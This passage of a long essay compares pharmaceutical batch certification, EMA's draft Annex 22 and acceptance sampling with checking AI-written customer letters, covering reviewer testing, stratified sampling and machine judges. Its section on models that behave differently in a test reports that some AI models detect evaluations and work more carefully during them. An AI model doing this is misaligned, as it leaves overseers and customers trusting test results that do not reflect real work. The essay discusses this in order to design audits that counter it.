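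Testing every tablet against the specification would not have helped, because every tablet would have passed. A more conscientious QP would have made little difference either, unless they happened to know the chemistry. The uniformity that lets a QP sign once for 300,000 tablets also meant that one bad decision contaminated batch after batch.

An office that relies on a tested AI system could make the same mistake. It might check that letters quote the right refund and use a polite tone, but not that they mention the customer's right to appeal. If the system always omits this, 40,000 faulty letters a day will pass the checks. The valsartan case suggests asking what new kind of error each change to the system could introduce, and taking odd results and customers' complaints seriously even when they concern something the standard checks don't cover.

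### Draft rules for AI in medicine factories

European regulators have drafted validation rules for AI itself. EMA's inspectors wrote *Annex 22*, a six-page draft addition to the GMP guide, with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates. PIC/S published it for comment. The annex covers AI models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability.

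The draft accepts only models that resemble a validated machine. A model must be static, meaning it does not keep learning during use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A frozen model that checks photographs of tablets and rejects cracked ones could qualify. Under the draft, large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that writes letters and answers questions, should not be used in critical applications. Companies may use them for less important work if qualified staff take responsibility for ensuring that the outputs are suitable. Purolea's use of AI to write production records would probably have counted as critical.

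The draft's requirements for permitted models follow the logic of process validation. An expert in the process first describes the model's task and the full range of inputs it will receive, including rare ones. The company divides these inputs into subgroups where that makes sense, for instance by factory, type of equipment or severity of defect. It then tests the model on examples not used to develop it. Staff who have seen the test examples should not help to train the same model. If the company is too small to separate these roles, they should do so only alongside a colleague who has not seen the examples.

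Before testing starts, the company must also set the results the model has to achieve. Under clause 4.3, these should be at least as good as the results of the process the model replaces. If human inspectors catch 85 of every 100 cracked tablets, the model has to catch at least 85.

This requires the company to know how well its people perform. Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured this. An office that uses AI to write letters would similarly need to know how often its employees got refunds wrong before it adopted AI. An overall comparison could also hide a new weakness if the AI wrote better routine letters than people did but worse replies to bereaved customers. The draft partly addresses this by allowing different targets for different subgroups.

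Once the model is in use, change control applies to the model, the system around it, the whole process it belongs to and any physical objects it takes as input. For example, if the factory changes the colour of its tablets, someone has to decide whether to retest the model, and a decision not to retest needs a full justification. Staff should also monitor whether the model still performs well and whether its inputs still resemble those used in the test.

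### Less testing in exchange for more reading

The draft also covers models whose output only informs a person's decision. Under clause 3.3, a company that has put less effort into testing such a model should include the person's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. It should also monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the company should keep records of the person's reviews, and someone may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model.

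Sachin Bhandari, a consultant at TrustBridge Compliance, calls this a trade and suggests that human review is the harder half (*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, Pharmaceutical Online). Most teams know how to test software, but few have practice showing that a person reviews consistently.

Replacing testing with careful human reading is expensive at high volume, because the office would again need a thousand reviewers to read all 40,000 letters a day. Giving ten reviewers seven seconds a letter wouldn't solve this, because monitoring their performance would show how much they missed. Under these clauses, the company has to test human reviewers as part of the process, so having a person check the output is not enough to excuse an untested model.

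Even careful reading of every output can miss an error that is obvious in the totals. Bhandari describes an unnamed European client that built an AI tool to classify manufacturing deviations. The tool read a description of the incident, questioned the employee who reported it, and proposed a risk level and corrective actions. Each proposal looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it.

During a periodic review, someone compared several months of approved results by site and found that every deviation from one site had been rated low or medium risk, though some should have been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile medicines, whereas this site did packaging. It gave a deviation a lower score when it didn't find words from that data, such as "sterile".

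The quality team understandably missed this, because each medium rating for a packaging fault was plausible on its own. The suspicious fact was that the site never had a serious problem, and no single proposal contained that fact. The draft's rules on subgroups would have helped, since they name geographical site as a possible way to divide up the test. Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs would also have helped.

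Bhandari does not say how many deviations or wrong ratings there were, or whether the errors affected any medicines. He also has a reason to stress that such systems need attention, because he advises on them as a consultant. But his explanation of how the error arose is clear enough for other companies to look for the same one.

The client responded by tightening change control, and now requires an assessment and an approved formal change before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on. The valsartan factory had changed its process without changing its tests, while here the same tool was used for different work. An office would have a similar problem if it tested an AI system on letters about late deliveries and then let another department use it for complaints about injuries.

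An office could copy the periodic review fairly easily, because its approval records already contain the data. It might compare the share of refunds granted across regions, products and types of customer. This would find errors that form a pattern, provided somebody sorts the results the right way, but it would miss a single invented refund among 40,000 letters.

### Whether the ban on language models will last

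The draft has no legal effect yet. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's notes of a February 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026). The notes also record that industry associations wanted the option of using LLMs in critical applications. EMA then expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but by June the expected date had moved to early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026). Annex 22 was still a draft when Bhandari's article appeared on 4 November.

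The regulators may stop basing their rules on whether a model is deterministic. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of inspectors, said in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters have to decide whether to consider instead how much a model could affect product quality and patients, and how well a company can reduce the risk.

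EMA held a workshop on this question, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed one for the drafters on 1 July. Industry wanted to know how it could use LLMs, and regulators wanted evidence about guardrails, meaning controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. According to the event's web page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts how reliably guardrails stop a model from making things up, how much human oversight a company still needs when it has them, and whether they keep working after the model changes. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for LLMs whatever safeguards a company adds.

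According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry and professional associations were to lead all six topics in the open session, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. EMA planned 35 minutes on human oversight, plus 20 for questions. The workshop has not so far changed the published draft. It shows that the regulators are willing to reconsider a complete ban, but a short list of permitted guardrails seems unlikely to settle such difficult questions.

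### What makes a hosted language model hard to validate

Many offices that produce AI-written letters use a hosted model, which runs on its supplier's computers and is used over the internet. Drapeau, who advises medicines manufacturers on AI, describes a validated state as a claim that earlier tests still count because the system is still sufficiently like the one that people tested. He identifies several ways a hosted LLM weakens that claim.

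One problem is that the supplier controls changes to the system. It can alter the model, the hidden instructions sent with each request, the safety filters or the computers that run the model. The office may not notice, and it can't assess a change it doesn't know about. A contract can help by requiring notice of changes and a fixed version of the model, although the supplier will probably withdraw that version eventually. The office could also run the same hundred test letters every morning and look for differences. A more thorough solution is to download a model that its supplier publishes for others to run, and to keep an unchanged copy. The office then has to maintain the system itself and may have to accept a weaker model.

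Another problem is that customers usually cannot inspect the enormous collections of text that developers use to train LLMs. If the office's test letters, or very similar ones, were in that text, the model may do well on the test because it has memorized the answers. Drapeau argues that customers can't rule this out. The problem may be easier to manage than he suggests, since the draft allows a company to collect its test data after training has finished. An office could use unpublished letters that arrived after the supplier froze the model. It would have to write new tests for each new model and make sure the supplier did not use the old ones for training.

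LLMs also usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a good letter one time and a bad one the next. Adjusting the settings reduces this variation. Drapeau points out that variation doesn't rule out validation in principle, because pharmaceutical laboratories already validate tests on living cells, even though the results differ slightly each time. The laboratories measure the variation and set limits on it. Similarly, an office could have the model answer each test letter 20 times and count the failures.

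The draft's emphasis on deterministic models therefore seems partly misplaced. A deterministic model gives the same answer to the same letter, but customers rarely send identical letters. The office needs similar letters to get similarly good answers. A deterministic model could still grant one customer a refund and refuse another because the second misspelled "refund".

Open-ended use may be the hardest problem for a general letter-writing system. The paracetamol process has known ingredients and a limited number of settings, so engineers can learn a lot from three batches. But nobody can list everything customers might write about, so the office can't show that its test covers the work, and a good result may be weak evidence about next week's letters.

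The practical response is to define a narrower task. Drapeau contrasts asking an LLM to find and summarise old deviations that may be relevant to a new one with asking it to determine the new one's cause. The second task needs much stronger evidence, even if the model and the records are the same. He notes that the FDA took a similar approach in draft guidance of January 2025, which proposed a seven-step assessment of whether an AI model is credible for one defined use. For the office, "answer customers" is too broad to test properly, but it could test "tell customers whose parcel is late when it will arrive, using the delivery database".

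### Qualifying a person and a system together

Drapeau's main argument is that the industry asks too much when it tries to validate an LLM in isolation. Medicines factories already depend on people, who behave differently from day to day and can't fully explain their decisions. A company trains operators for particular tasks, checks that they can do those tasks, monitors their performance and reassesses them when the work changes, but GMP doesn't require them to be identical.

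His model for doing this with AI is the test factories use for filling vials with sterile medicine. Staff go through the whole filling routine with a nutrient broth in place of the medicine. If microbes got in, they grow in the broth. A failure might come from the room, the equipment or the way someone moved their hands, so the test checks all of them together. Drapeau says he has seen one fail because of technique alone.

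For AI, this means qualifying a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task. To qualify, the reviewer would have to find specific faults, such as an invented reference, an altered fact or an unsupported causal claim, under realistic time pressure. A certificate from a general AI course would not count. If the person, version or task changes, the company has to consider whether the qualification still holds.

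The office could test a reviewer by mixing letters with known errors into the reviewer's normal pile and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds nearly all of them at 12 minutes a letter, the office has some evidence for relying on that reviewer at that speed. It would need a separate test before asking the same person to work at two minutes a letter.

The comparison between people and models has limits, though. When an operator has a bad day, the effect is usually confined to the work that person touches, and colleagues with different habits may notice. Every copy of an AI model has the same weaknesses, so adding copies does not provide the second opinion that a different person might. The deviation classifier at the packaging site made the same kind of mistake for months. A company also has long experience of how tired or poorly trained people fail, but much less of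 how a new model fails.

Drapeau concedes that reviewers have a harder job than operators in a filling room, who can see the process they are carrying out, because reviewers see only the finished text. That text may be just as fluent when it is wrong. Asking the model to explain its answer only produces more text, which may not reflect how it reached that answer. Drapeau also accepts that automation bias makes these errors harder to catch. He reports no trial of his scheme, and his business includes advice on qualifying staff to use AI, so the scheme is best treated as a promising proposal.

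It would also take a lot of work. Suppose the office's ten reviewers each handle three kinds of letter, and the supplier releases a significantly different model four times a year. If each reviewer had to be retested on each kind of letter after every release, the office would run 120 tests a year, each with fresh examples so that reviewers could not remember the answers. The office could reduce that number by keeping each model version for longer or by giving each reviewer only one kind of letter.

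## What a tested sample shows about the rest

Retesting reviewers and models shows the office how well they handled the test letters, but not whether today's 40,000 letters are good. Similarly, a validated manufacturing process doesn't guarantee that a particular batch is good, so the factory also tests some units of the batch before the QP certifies it. Deciding whether to accept a whole batch by testing some of its items is called acceptance sampling. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the American standards institute NIST, the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to fire.

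### The arithmetic of a clean sample

Suppose a share p of the items in a large batch is faulty. One item drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p. Taking it out hardly changes a large batch, so the next item is also sound with probability 1 − p, and both are sound with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n items:

chance that all n items pass = (1 − p)^n

For example, to test a batch of injections for sterility, a laboratory adds the contents of some vials to two kinds of nutrient broth and waits at least 14 days to see whether microbes grow. For a batch of more than 500 vials, the minimum sample for each broth is 2% of the batch or 20 vials, whichever is less. Australia's medicines regulator, TGA (2006), reproduces this rule from the European and American pharmacopoeias, the official books of test methods. According to *Prüfung auf Sterilität nach international harmonisierten Vorschriften*,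 a German guide to the harmonised test, these minimums are compulsory in the American and Japanese texts but only recommended in the European one.

Any batch of 1,000 vials or more can therefore meet the minimum with 20 vials per broth. If 100 vials in a batch of 10,000 are contaminated, the chance that 20 sampled vials are all clean is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the batch would usually pass. With 500 contaminated vials, it would pass about 36% of the time.

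Retesting after a failure makes a contaminated batch more likely to be accepted. Until 1998 the European rules let a laboratory test again after a failure, in case the operator had introduced the microbes. TGA calculates the effect for samples of ten from a batch in which 5% of units are contaminated. The first test detects the contamination 40% of the time, but both tests detect it only 16% of the time, so 84 of every 100 such batches would be accepted. Laboratories may now repeat a test only if they can show that the first was invalid for reasons unrelated to the product. An office that draws a fresh sample of letters whenever the first contains a bad one would also be more likely to accept a bad batch.

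The formula also gives the number of items that must be tested, with no faults found, to rule out a given fault rate. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means that if the true rate were that high, a sample of this size would have no faults no more than 5% of the time.

| Fault rate to rule out | Fault-free items needed | Reading time at 12 minutes a letter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 12 hours |
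| 1% | 299 | 60 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599 hours |

The office's ten reviewers can read 400 letters a day between them. If they read 299 and found nothing wrong, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the day's letters were faulty. Almost 400 letters could still be faulty. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% would take the reviewers about seven and a half days.

The batch size barely affects these numbers unless the sample is a large part of the batch. The same sample of 299 letters would be enough for a batch of 40,000 or four million. This makes sampling attractive at high volume, but a 1% fault rate in four million letters still means 40,000 faulty letters.

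*What Do We Expect from LLMs? (2026)*, a survey of tests for language models, contains a real sample of this kind. The author checked 200 of the 980,323 records that an early stage of the search had excluded and found none that belonged in the survey. If the 200 were a simple random sample, the fault rate could still have been about 1.5%, or more than 14,000 wrongly excluded records. The author rightly says that the check does not prove that the number of wrongly excluded records is negligible.

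### Accepting a batch with some faults

A rule that rejects the batch after a single fault can also reject good batches. If only 0.1% of letters are faulty, a sample of 299 will contain at least one faulty letter about 26% of the time. Most industrial sampling plans therefore specify both how many items to test and how many faults to tolerate.

An operating characteristic curve plots a sampling plan's chance of accepting a batch against the batch's true fault rate. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which inspectors test 134 items from a batch of 1,000 and accept the batch if they find no more than three faults. They would accept a batch with 1% faults about 97% of the time and one with 5% faults about 8% of the time. The outcome is much less certain for fault rates between those two.

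The buyer and seller choose two points on the curve. The first is the acceptance quality limit, the highest fault rate they agree to tolerate, and a plan normally accepts 95% of batches at that rate. The second is a higher rate that the buyer considers unacceptable, at which the plan normally accepts only 10% of batches. With an acceptance quality limit of 1%, an accepted batch can therefore still have more than 1% faults. If the office adopted a limit, it would be agreeing to send some bad letters, and it should decide whether its customers would accept that before choosing the limit.

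Distinguishing two fault rates takes many more tests when the rates are closer together. For a batch of 500, according to the chapter, 51 tests are enough to distinguish a 5% fault rate from 15% with moderate reliability. Distinguishing 5% from 8% takes 226 tests, nearly half the batch.

A double sampling plan can reduce the number of items tested. Inspectors first test 88 of the 1,000 items, accept the batch if they find no more than one fault, and reject it if they find four or more. If they find two or three, they test another 88 and accept the batch if the two samples have no more than four faults in total. This protects the buyer about as well as a single sample of 134, and a very good or very bad batch usually needs only the first 88 tests. Unlike the old sterility retest, the plan sets the second sample in advance and counts the faults from both samples.

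Rejecting a batch also creates work. Factories sometimes inspect every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones, which limits the average fault rate of the items they ship. The ten reviewers would need 100 days to do this for one day's letters, so they would instead have to find the cause, have the system write the letters again and draw a new sample.

### Why factories don't rely on the final test

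For medicines sterilised in their final containers, regulators generally want no more than a one-in-a-million chance that a given vial is non-sterile, according to PIC/S's *Recommendation on Sterility Testing* (2007). Showing this by sampling would mean testing about three million vials and finding them all sterile. PIC/S says the sterility test cannot show that a whole batch is sterile, although it may help to identify one that isn't.

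The evidence has to come from the process instead. Under parametric release, a company releases a batch based on the steriliser's records, such as temperature, pressure and time, without a sterility test on the finished product. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018) allows this only with the regulator's approval, and only for products sterilised in their final container by heat or radiation. The company must also measure how many microbes each batch contains before sterilisation. At least two people, or one person and a validated computer system, must independently check the steriliser's records.

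If the steriliser misses its approved settings, passing a sterility test cannot rescue the batch, because 20 clean vials are such weak evidence.

Real-time release testing extends the idea to other qualities. A factory might measure the paracetamol in each part of the powder as it flows towards the press, and use those readings in place of a laboratory test on finished tablets. The *Guideline on Real Time Release Testing (2025)* allows this to replace some or all finished-product tests. The measurements must accurately predict the finished product's qualities, and if they fail, the company can't use the laboratory test instead. The batch's certificate of analysis gives the result as "Complies if tested".

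An office can collect process data too. Its software can record which model version wrote a letter, whether the delivery database responded, and whether the refund in the letter matches the one in the accounts. If the database was down for an hour, the office should hold that hour's letters even if 20 of them look fine. Engineers know how heat kills microbes, so they can calculate from the steriliser's records how many should survive, but nobody has a comparable theory linking a language model's records to the truth of what it wrote. The office can therefore use process data to confirm a refund, but not yet to release a page of advice unread.

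Annex 16 also requires samples of imported medicine to represent the whole batch. If staff take them at the foreign factory, the samples must travel under conditions equivalent to the batch's, and the company must set limits on the time between sampling and import. Otherwise the laboratory might test tablets shipped in a cool parcel while patients get tablets shipped in a hot container. For the same reason, the office should take its sample from the letters customers will receive, after other software has filled in the names and amounts.

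### What could count as a batch of AI outputs

A clean sample is good evidence about the rest of the batch only if it was drawn at random, the batch was uniform enough to support the conclusion, the faults were recognisable and the test was reliable.

Random sampling is easier with letters than with vials. A computer can number all 40,000 letters and pick 299 at random, and reading a letter doesn't use it up. The main danger is that reviewers will choose letters for convenience, by taking those at the top of the queue or skipping the long ones.

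A random sample gives a fair estimate of the fault rate in those 40,000 letters even if they cover everything from late parcels to injuries. Uniformity matters when the office wants to draw conclusions about tomorrow's letters, or about one part of today's. A sample of 299 letters with no faults may include only two about injuries, which is almost no evidence of how the system handles them.

For sterility testing, the TGA defines a batch as a collection of containers that have the same risk of contamination. If the factory sterilises them in several loads, it should test each load separately. By analogy, a batch of AI outputs would be the outputs of one model version, doing one task with the same instructions, settings and data sources, over one short period. If the supplier updates the model at noon, the outputs from before and after the update belong to different batches.

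Narrow batches require more reading, because each needs its own sample. An office with eight kinds of letter would have to read 2,392 letters a day to show that each kind had fewer than 1% faults, about six times what its reviewers can manage. It could spread each sample over several days, but only if nothing relevant changed in the meantime. Freezing the model would help keep conditions the same. For a small and sensitive group, such as 30 letters a day to bereaved customers, sampling saves little reading, and the office should read them all.

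Factories also sample where trouble is most likely. For medicines filled under sterile conditions, TGA wants the sample to include the first and last vials from each filling point and the first vials filled after a breakdown. The office could likewise read the first 50 letters after every software change. It should leave these letters out of its estimate of the overall fault rate because they are not a random sample.

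### Rare, shared and changing faults

In an overall fault rate, a misspelled name counts as much as a dangerous instruction. The office should therefore count serious faults separately, but it can learn little about them from sampling. Suppose one letter in 10,000 contains an instruction to keep using a product that could catch fire. The system would send four such letters a day, and a random sample of 299 would include one on only about 3% of days. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 30,000 clean letters, or 75 days of reading. For a danger this specific, the office would do better to have software hold every letter that mentions the product.

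AI systems also make the same mistake many times, which can help reviewers find it. If a wrong instruction spoils 5% of the letters, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including a spoiled one. A sample is more likely to miss a mistake that affects only a small group. If a price change in one region spoils 200 of the 40,000 letters, a random sample of 299 has about a 78% chance of including one of them. If it spoils only 40, the chance falls to about 26%.

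A shared fault also makes the sample weaker evidence about the system than its size suggests. If the 299 letters sampled that morning all concerned one warehouse strike, they would mostly test how the model handles that strike. The sample would still accurately represent that morning's letters.

A larger sample also can't reveal a fault that the test can't detect. The European Commission notes that the broths used in sterility tests support the growth of only some microbes, so a vial can be contaminated and still pass. Laboratories similarly missed a contaminant in valsartan because their tests weren't designed to detect it. Reviewers of AI outputs could miss errors about the right to appeal if their checklist left it out.

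A sample also goes out of date. Even with the same model, customers may change, for instance if a product recall brings in a new kind of complaint. So Tuesday's letters need some evidence from Tuesday, however good Monday's sample was.

### Models that behave differently in a test

Being tested can't make a tablet work better. But some AI models can tell, at least some of the time, that they are being tested, and developers have seen models mention this in their written reasoning. If a model is more careful during tests, customers receive less careful work than the work that was tested.

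In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and used full pollution controls only during them. Testing more cars in the same laboratory would have produced more good results. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

The test letters and the real letters come from different populations, so finding no errors in 2,995 test letters does not give 95% assurance about the real ones. This problem is especially serious for the hundred test letters that an office might run every morning, because they never change and no customer is waiting for a reply.

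The office can avoid much of this problem by sampling real letters after the model has written them. By then, the model can't adjust its work in response to the selection. For this to work, the office can't mark the chosen letters in advance, for example by sending them through a separate account that the model can see.

The office has to do some testing before a new model writes to any customer. It can make that test look as much like normal work as possible, then hold the first real batches until people have read a larger sample than usual. Holding batches works less well for an AI agent, because the agent has already carried out its actions by the time anyone samples them.

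### Reviewers who miss faults

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a reviewer who opens a bad letter always notices. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of faulty items that a reviewer who looks at them detects. If it is s, a random letter gets flagged as faulty with probability s × p, and the formula becomes:

chance that the sample looks clean = (1 − s × p)^n

If a reader catches 60% of faults, the office needs 99 apparently clean letters instead of 59 to rule out a 5% fault rate, 498 instead of 299 to rule out 1%, and 4,992 instead of 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. A second reader would raise the share caught to 84% if the two readers' misses were unrelated, but readers often overlook the same difficult faults. If nobody recognises a certain kind of fault, no sample is large enough to rule it out.

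Pharmaceutical laboratories confirm that their tests can detect microbes. They add microbes to the broth and check for growth both with and without the medicine, since some medicines suppress it. If the added microbes fail to grow, PIC/S treats the test as invalid. Mixing letters with known errors into a reviewer's pile similarly shows whether the reviewer can catch errors.

Reviewers also flag good letters by mistake. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how to correct an estimate for both kinds of error. If r is the share of sampled letters that reviewers flag, and f is the share of good letters they wrongly flag, then:

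true fault rate = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the office's reviewers flag 4% of letters, wrongly flag 1% of good ones and catch 60% of bad ones. The estimated fault rate is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 5.1%.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the figures used in it. If the office measured sensitivity with 50 planted errors and its reviewers found 30, their true sensitivity could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. The estimated fault rate then ranges from about 4.2% to 6.7%, even before allowing for chance in the sample of letters. The office can narrow that range by planting more errors, but not by reading more ordinary letters. The planted errors must also be about as hard to spot as real ones.

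False alarms matter most when faults are rare. With a true fault rate of 0.1%, reviewers who wrongly flag 1% of good letters would raise about 17 false alarms for every real fault they caught. An expert should therefore recheck the flagged letters. Such rechecking revealed false alarms in *Beyond Compilation (2026)*, a study of AI translations of mathematical statements into a computer language. People audited 74 translations that an automatic check had rejected and judged 16 of them faithful. They found almost no errors in a separate sample of accepted translations, so auditing only accepted translations would have missed the wrongly rejected ones.

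### Reading some letters more than others

Stratified sampling divides the batch into groups and draws a random sample from each. It suits an office where a small share of the letters matter more than the rest. Suppose 1,000 of the 40,000 letters concern injuries. A simple random sample of 400 would include about ten of them, while a stratified sample of the same size could include 200 injury letters and 200 of the others.

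It then has to weight each group's fault rate by that group's share of all the letters. Suppose reviewers find ten faults in a sample of 200 injury letters and two in a sample of 200 others, which gives fault rates of 5% and 1%. Pooling the samples gives 12 faults in 400 letters, or 3%, which is too high because injury letters are only a fortieth of the total. The weighted estimate is about 1.1%.

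Choi and colleagues tested stratified sampling on AI answers to 8,000 multiple-choice exam questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated 5,000 audits in which people checked only some of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54% of the questions correctly. With 200 answers checked, estimates of this accuracy rate were typically off by 4.56 percentage points when the checks were split equally among the groups, and by 2.46 points when they were split in proportion to group size.

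A plain random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so good stratification reduced the error a little, while poor stratification made it considerably larger. Equal shares put too many checks on small groups. An office that particularly wants to know about injury letters may be right to choose equal shares, but it will know less about the total.

The method worked even though the models' stated confidence was unreliable. On a harder test with images, one model's average confidence was nearly 60 points above its accuracy. Confidence was still useful for grouping the answers because people checked a random sample from every group. If they had checked only the answers the model was unsure about, they would have missed its confident mistakes.

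Letters arrive all day, and an office that doesn't want to wait for a complete batch can use a continuous sampling plan. In the simplest, which the American engineer Harold Dodge published in 1943, inspectors check every item until they have seen a set number in a row without a fault. They then check only a random fraction until they find a fault, when they go back to checking everything.

Suppose the office reads every letter until 100 in a row are good, and then reads one in 200. If reviewers catch every fault and 0.1% of letters are faulty, the plan needs about 220 readings a day, which ten reviewers can manage. At a fault rate of 1% it needs about 540, more than the ten can read. If the rate suddenly jumped to 10%, the system would write about 2,000 more letters on average, 200 of them bad, before reviewers found a fault. Reviewers would then almost never see 100 good letters in a row,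 so the plan would in effect require the system to stop.

The stopping rule is useful only if the office follows it, even when that means letting letters wait because the staff can't do all the reading the plan requires. The plan also removes few faults in normal times, since nobody reads most of the letters. It mainly shows when the process has deteriorated, and someone still has to find out why. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* makes the general point, in its part on *Acceptance Sampling*, that sampling is no substitute for controlling the process.

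### Adding a machine judge

A second AI model can read all 40,000 letters in a day, which no team of ten could do. Its judgements will contain errors, and people can measure those errors on a random sample. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. In its simplest form:

estimated fault rate = rate the machine finds in the unchecked letters + (rate people find in the sample − rate the machine finds in the sample)

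Suppose the machine flags 3% of the letters that people haven't read. In a random sample of 400 letters, people find 20 bad ones (5%), while the machine flags 14 (3.5%), including 12 of those 20. The machine therefore seems to understate the rate of bad letters by 1.5 points, so the corrected estimate for the unread letters is 4.5%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation? (2026)* explains that the method stays unbiased even if the machine is badly biased, because the human sample measures the machine's bias and the formula removes it. In this example, using the machine alongside the human sample would reduce the estimate's typical error from 1.1 points to about 0.8. The office would have had to read about 750 letters to get the same precision without the machine.

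If the machine often disagrees with people, its judgements add noise. A common version of the method therefore multiplies them by a weight, which can be zero if they are useless. With the right weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human sample alone, but choosing that weight from a small sample adds some uncertainty.

Recent measurements suggest that using a machine judge doesn't always reduce the number of human checks needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's exam answers, which gave 56 pairs. They used a correction like the one for imperfect reviewers, rather than prediction-powered inference. Even on favourable assumptions, the machine judge reduced human checks in only six pairs, and in none on the test with images.

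Judges that looked accurate were often of little use. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time about GPT-5.5's answers, yet relying on it would have required about four times as many human checks as auditing the answers without it. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 80% without finding any mistakes. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging a much weaker model, needed about 30% fewer human checks. An office whose letters are 99% good should be even more wary of a judge with 99% accuracy, because approving every letter would achieve the same score.

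These were exam questions with known answers, and looking up a customer's refund in a database is easier for a judge than solving a physics problem. But the result is a good reason for an office to test its own judge before it has people read fewer letters.

The office should also remeasure the judge's error rates when the model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 when grading one model's biology answers and 0.09 when grading another's. Correcting both models' results with error rates measured on only one of them could make the better model appear, with high confidence, to be the worse one. An office that reused last year's error rates could make this mistake when deciding whether to accept its supplier's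 new model.

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes a way to plan the human work. The machine rates everything, people rate a random subsample, and the planner calculates how large the subsample must be for the required precision. The machine assists the human reviewers, and its agreement with them is no longer used to justify replacing them.

The random choice is essential. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback (2026)* notes that most work on these methods assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people check. But reviewers tend to follow their suspicions, reading more refund letters after they find a bad one. Newer methods allow some of this. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference (2026)*, which is meant for monitoring AI already in use in healthcare, sends people more of the cases where the machine's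 judgement is likely to be wrong. Software has to control and record each case's chance of selection so that the estimate can allow for it. If a reviewer picks letters on a hunch, nobody knows their chances of selection, so the office should investigate what the reviewer finds but leave it out of the calculation.

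## How many certifications one person can do well

Even when software chooses which letters people read, each person can read only so many attentively in a day. The QPs' profession has published very little about where that limit lies.

### QPs' workloads

The usual figure for the United Kingdom is 350 QPs. It comes from a May 2022 article in European Pharmaceutical Review by Lynne Byers of the company NSF, who called this a stark shortage for an industry of more than 60,000 people. Byers gave no source for the number, and NSF sells QP training courses, so it benefits if companies believe QPs are running short.

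No official count exists to compare it with. MHRA's *FOI 23/263* (2023), a reply to a freedom of information request, confirms that the UK medicines regulator has the names of the QPs on each company's licence but no list of everyone eligible. Three professional bodies each keep a register of their eligible members, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Guidance Notes 2025* (2025). The online version of the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Register of Eligible Qualified Persons* (2024) is incomplete because members can choose whether to appear.

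Cogent Skills' *Future-Ready* (2026), a report by the skills body for the science industries, puts the number of quality assurance and regulatory professionals in UK medicines manufacturing at 9,382. It also counts 476 companies whose main activity is manufacturing, so 350 QPs would be too few for each company to have its own. Some of those companies may not need a QP, and one QP can work for several, so the figure of 350 is possible, but it could be too low.

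There is little evidence of a QP shortage. A retired QP wrote in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *We need more industry QPs* that more QPs are retiring than qualifying. But when Cogent Skills telephoned 56 employers, nearly all of them small, only 7% said their most critical skills gap was in quality control or quality assurance, compared with 24% for commercial work. Some employers did say that quality staff with weak analytical judgement or report writing can delay a batch's release.

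Nobody appears to publish the number of batches each QP certifies, and figures for the time a batch takes are almost as scarce. The trade magazine APR (2022) mentions a large, unnamed manufacturer where batch review used to take a team of five 40 hours, though it is unclear whether that means 40 hours each or in total. According to the article, one person now does the job in a minute with new software. In that time, a person can see that the software has flagged no problems but can hardly review anything.

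The wait for a reviewed record can be much longer than the review itself. BioPharm International's *Streamlining Batch Record Review and Approval* describes 30 days as common, and reports that some companies cut this to under ten days and then to a day or less for over 90% of batches. It advises companies to mark clearly which values are targets and which are requirements, and to resist the extra checks and signatures they tend to add after every mistake. Reviewers also lose time looking for information. According to Kar's *Autonomous Batch Disposition*, a typical review means searching several separate record systems.

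The time a batch needs also varies. Richard O'Sullivan, an inspector at the Irish medicines regulator HPRA, told QPs at a conference in May 2026 that they may need to review more of the documents for each batch when a factory keeps its licence but has unresolved critical findings (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Question & Answers*). A daily quota based on a month without such findings would be too high for that factory.

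The European QP Association could ask its members how many batches they certify, but in late 2025 it asked instead about audit trails, the electronic logs that show who changed which data, and about the reference files for medicines in clinical trials. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's earlier *Survey of QPs on Remote Certification* (2021) is more revealing. More than 300 QPs answered questions about certifying from somewhere other than the factory. Only 58% had summaries of process validation available, although the validated process is the main reason for trusting the untested tablets. A fifth were satisfied with limited data. A QP with fewer documents can certify faster, so speed alone is a poor measure of how well a QP copes with the workload.

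### What QPs have missed

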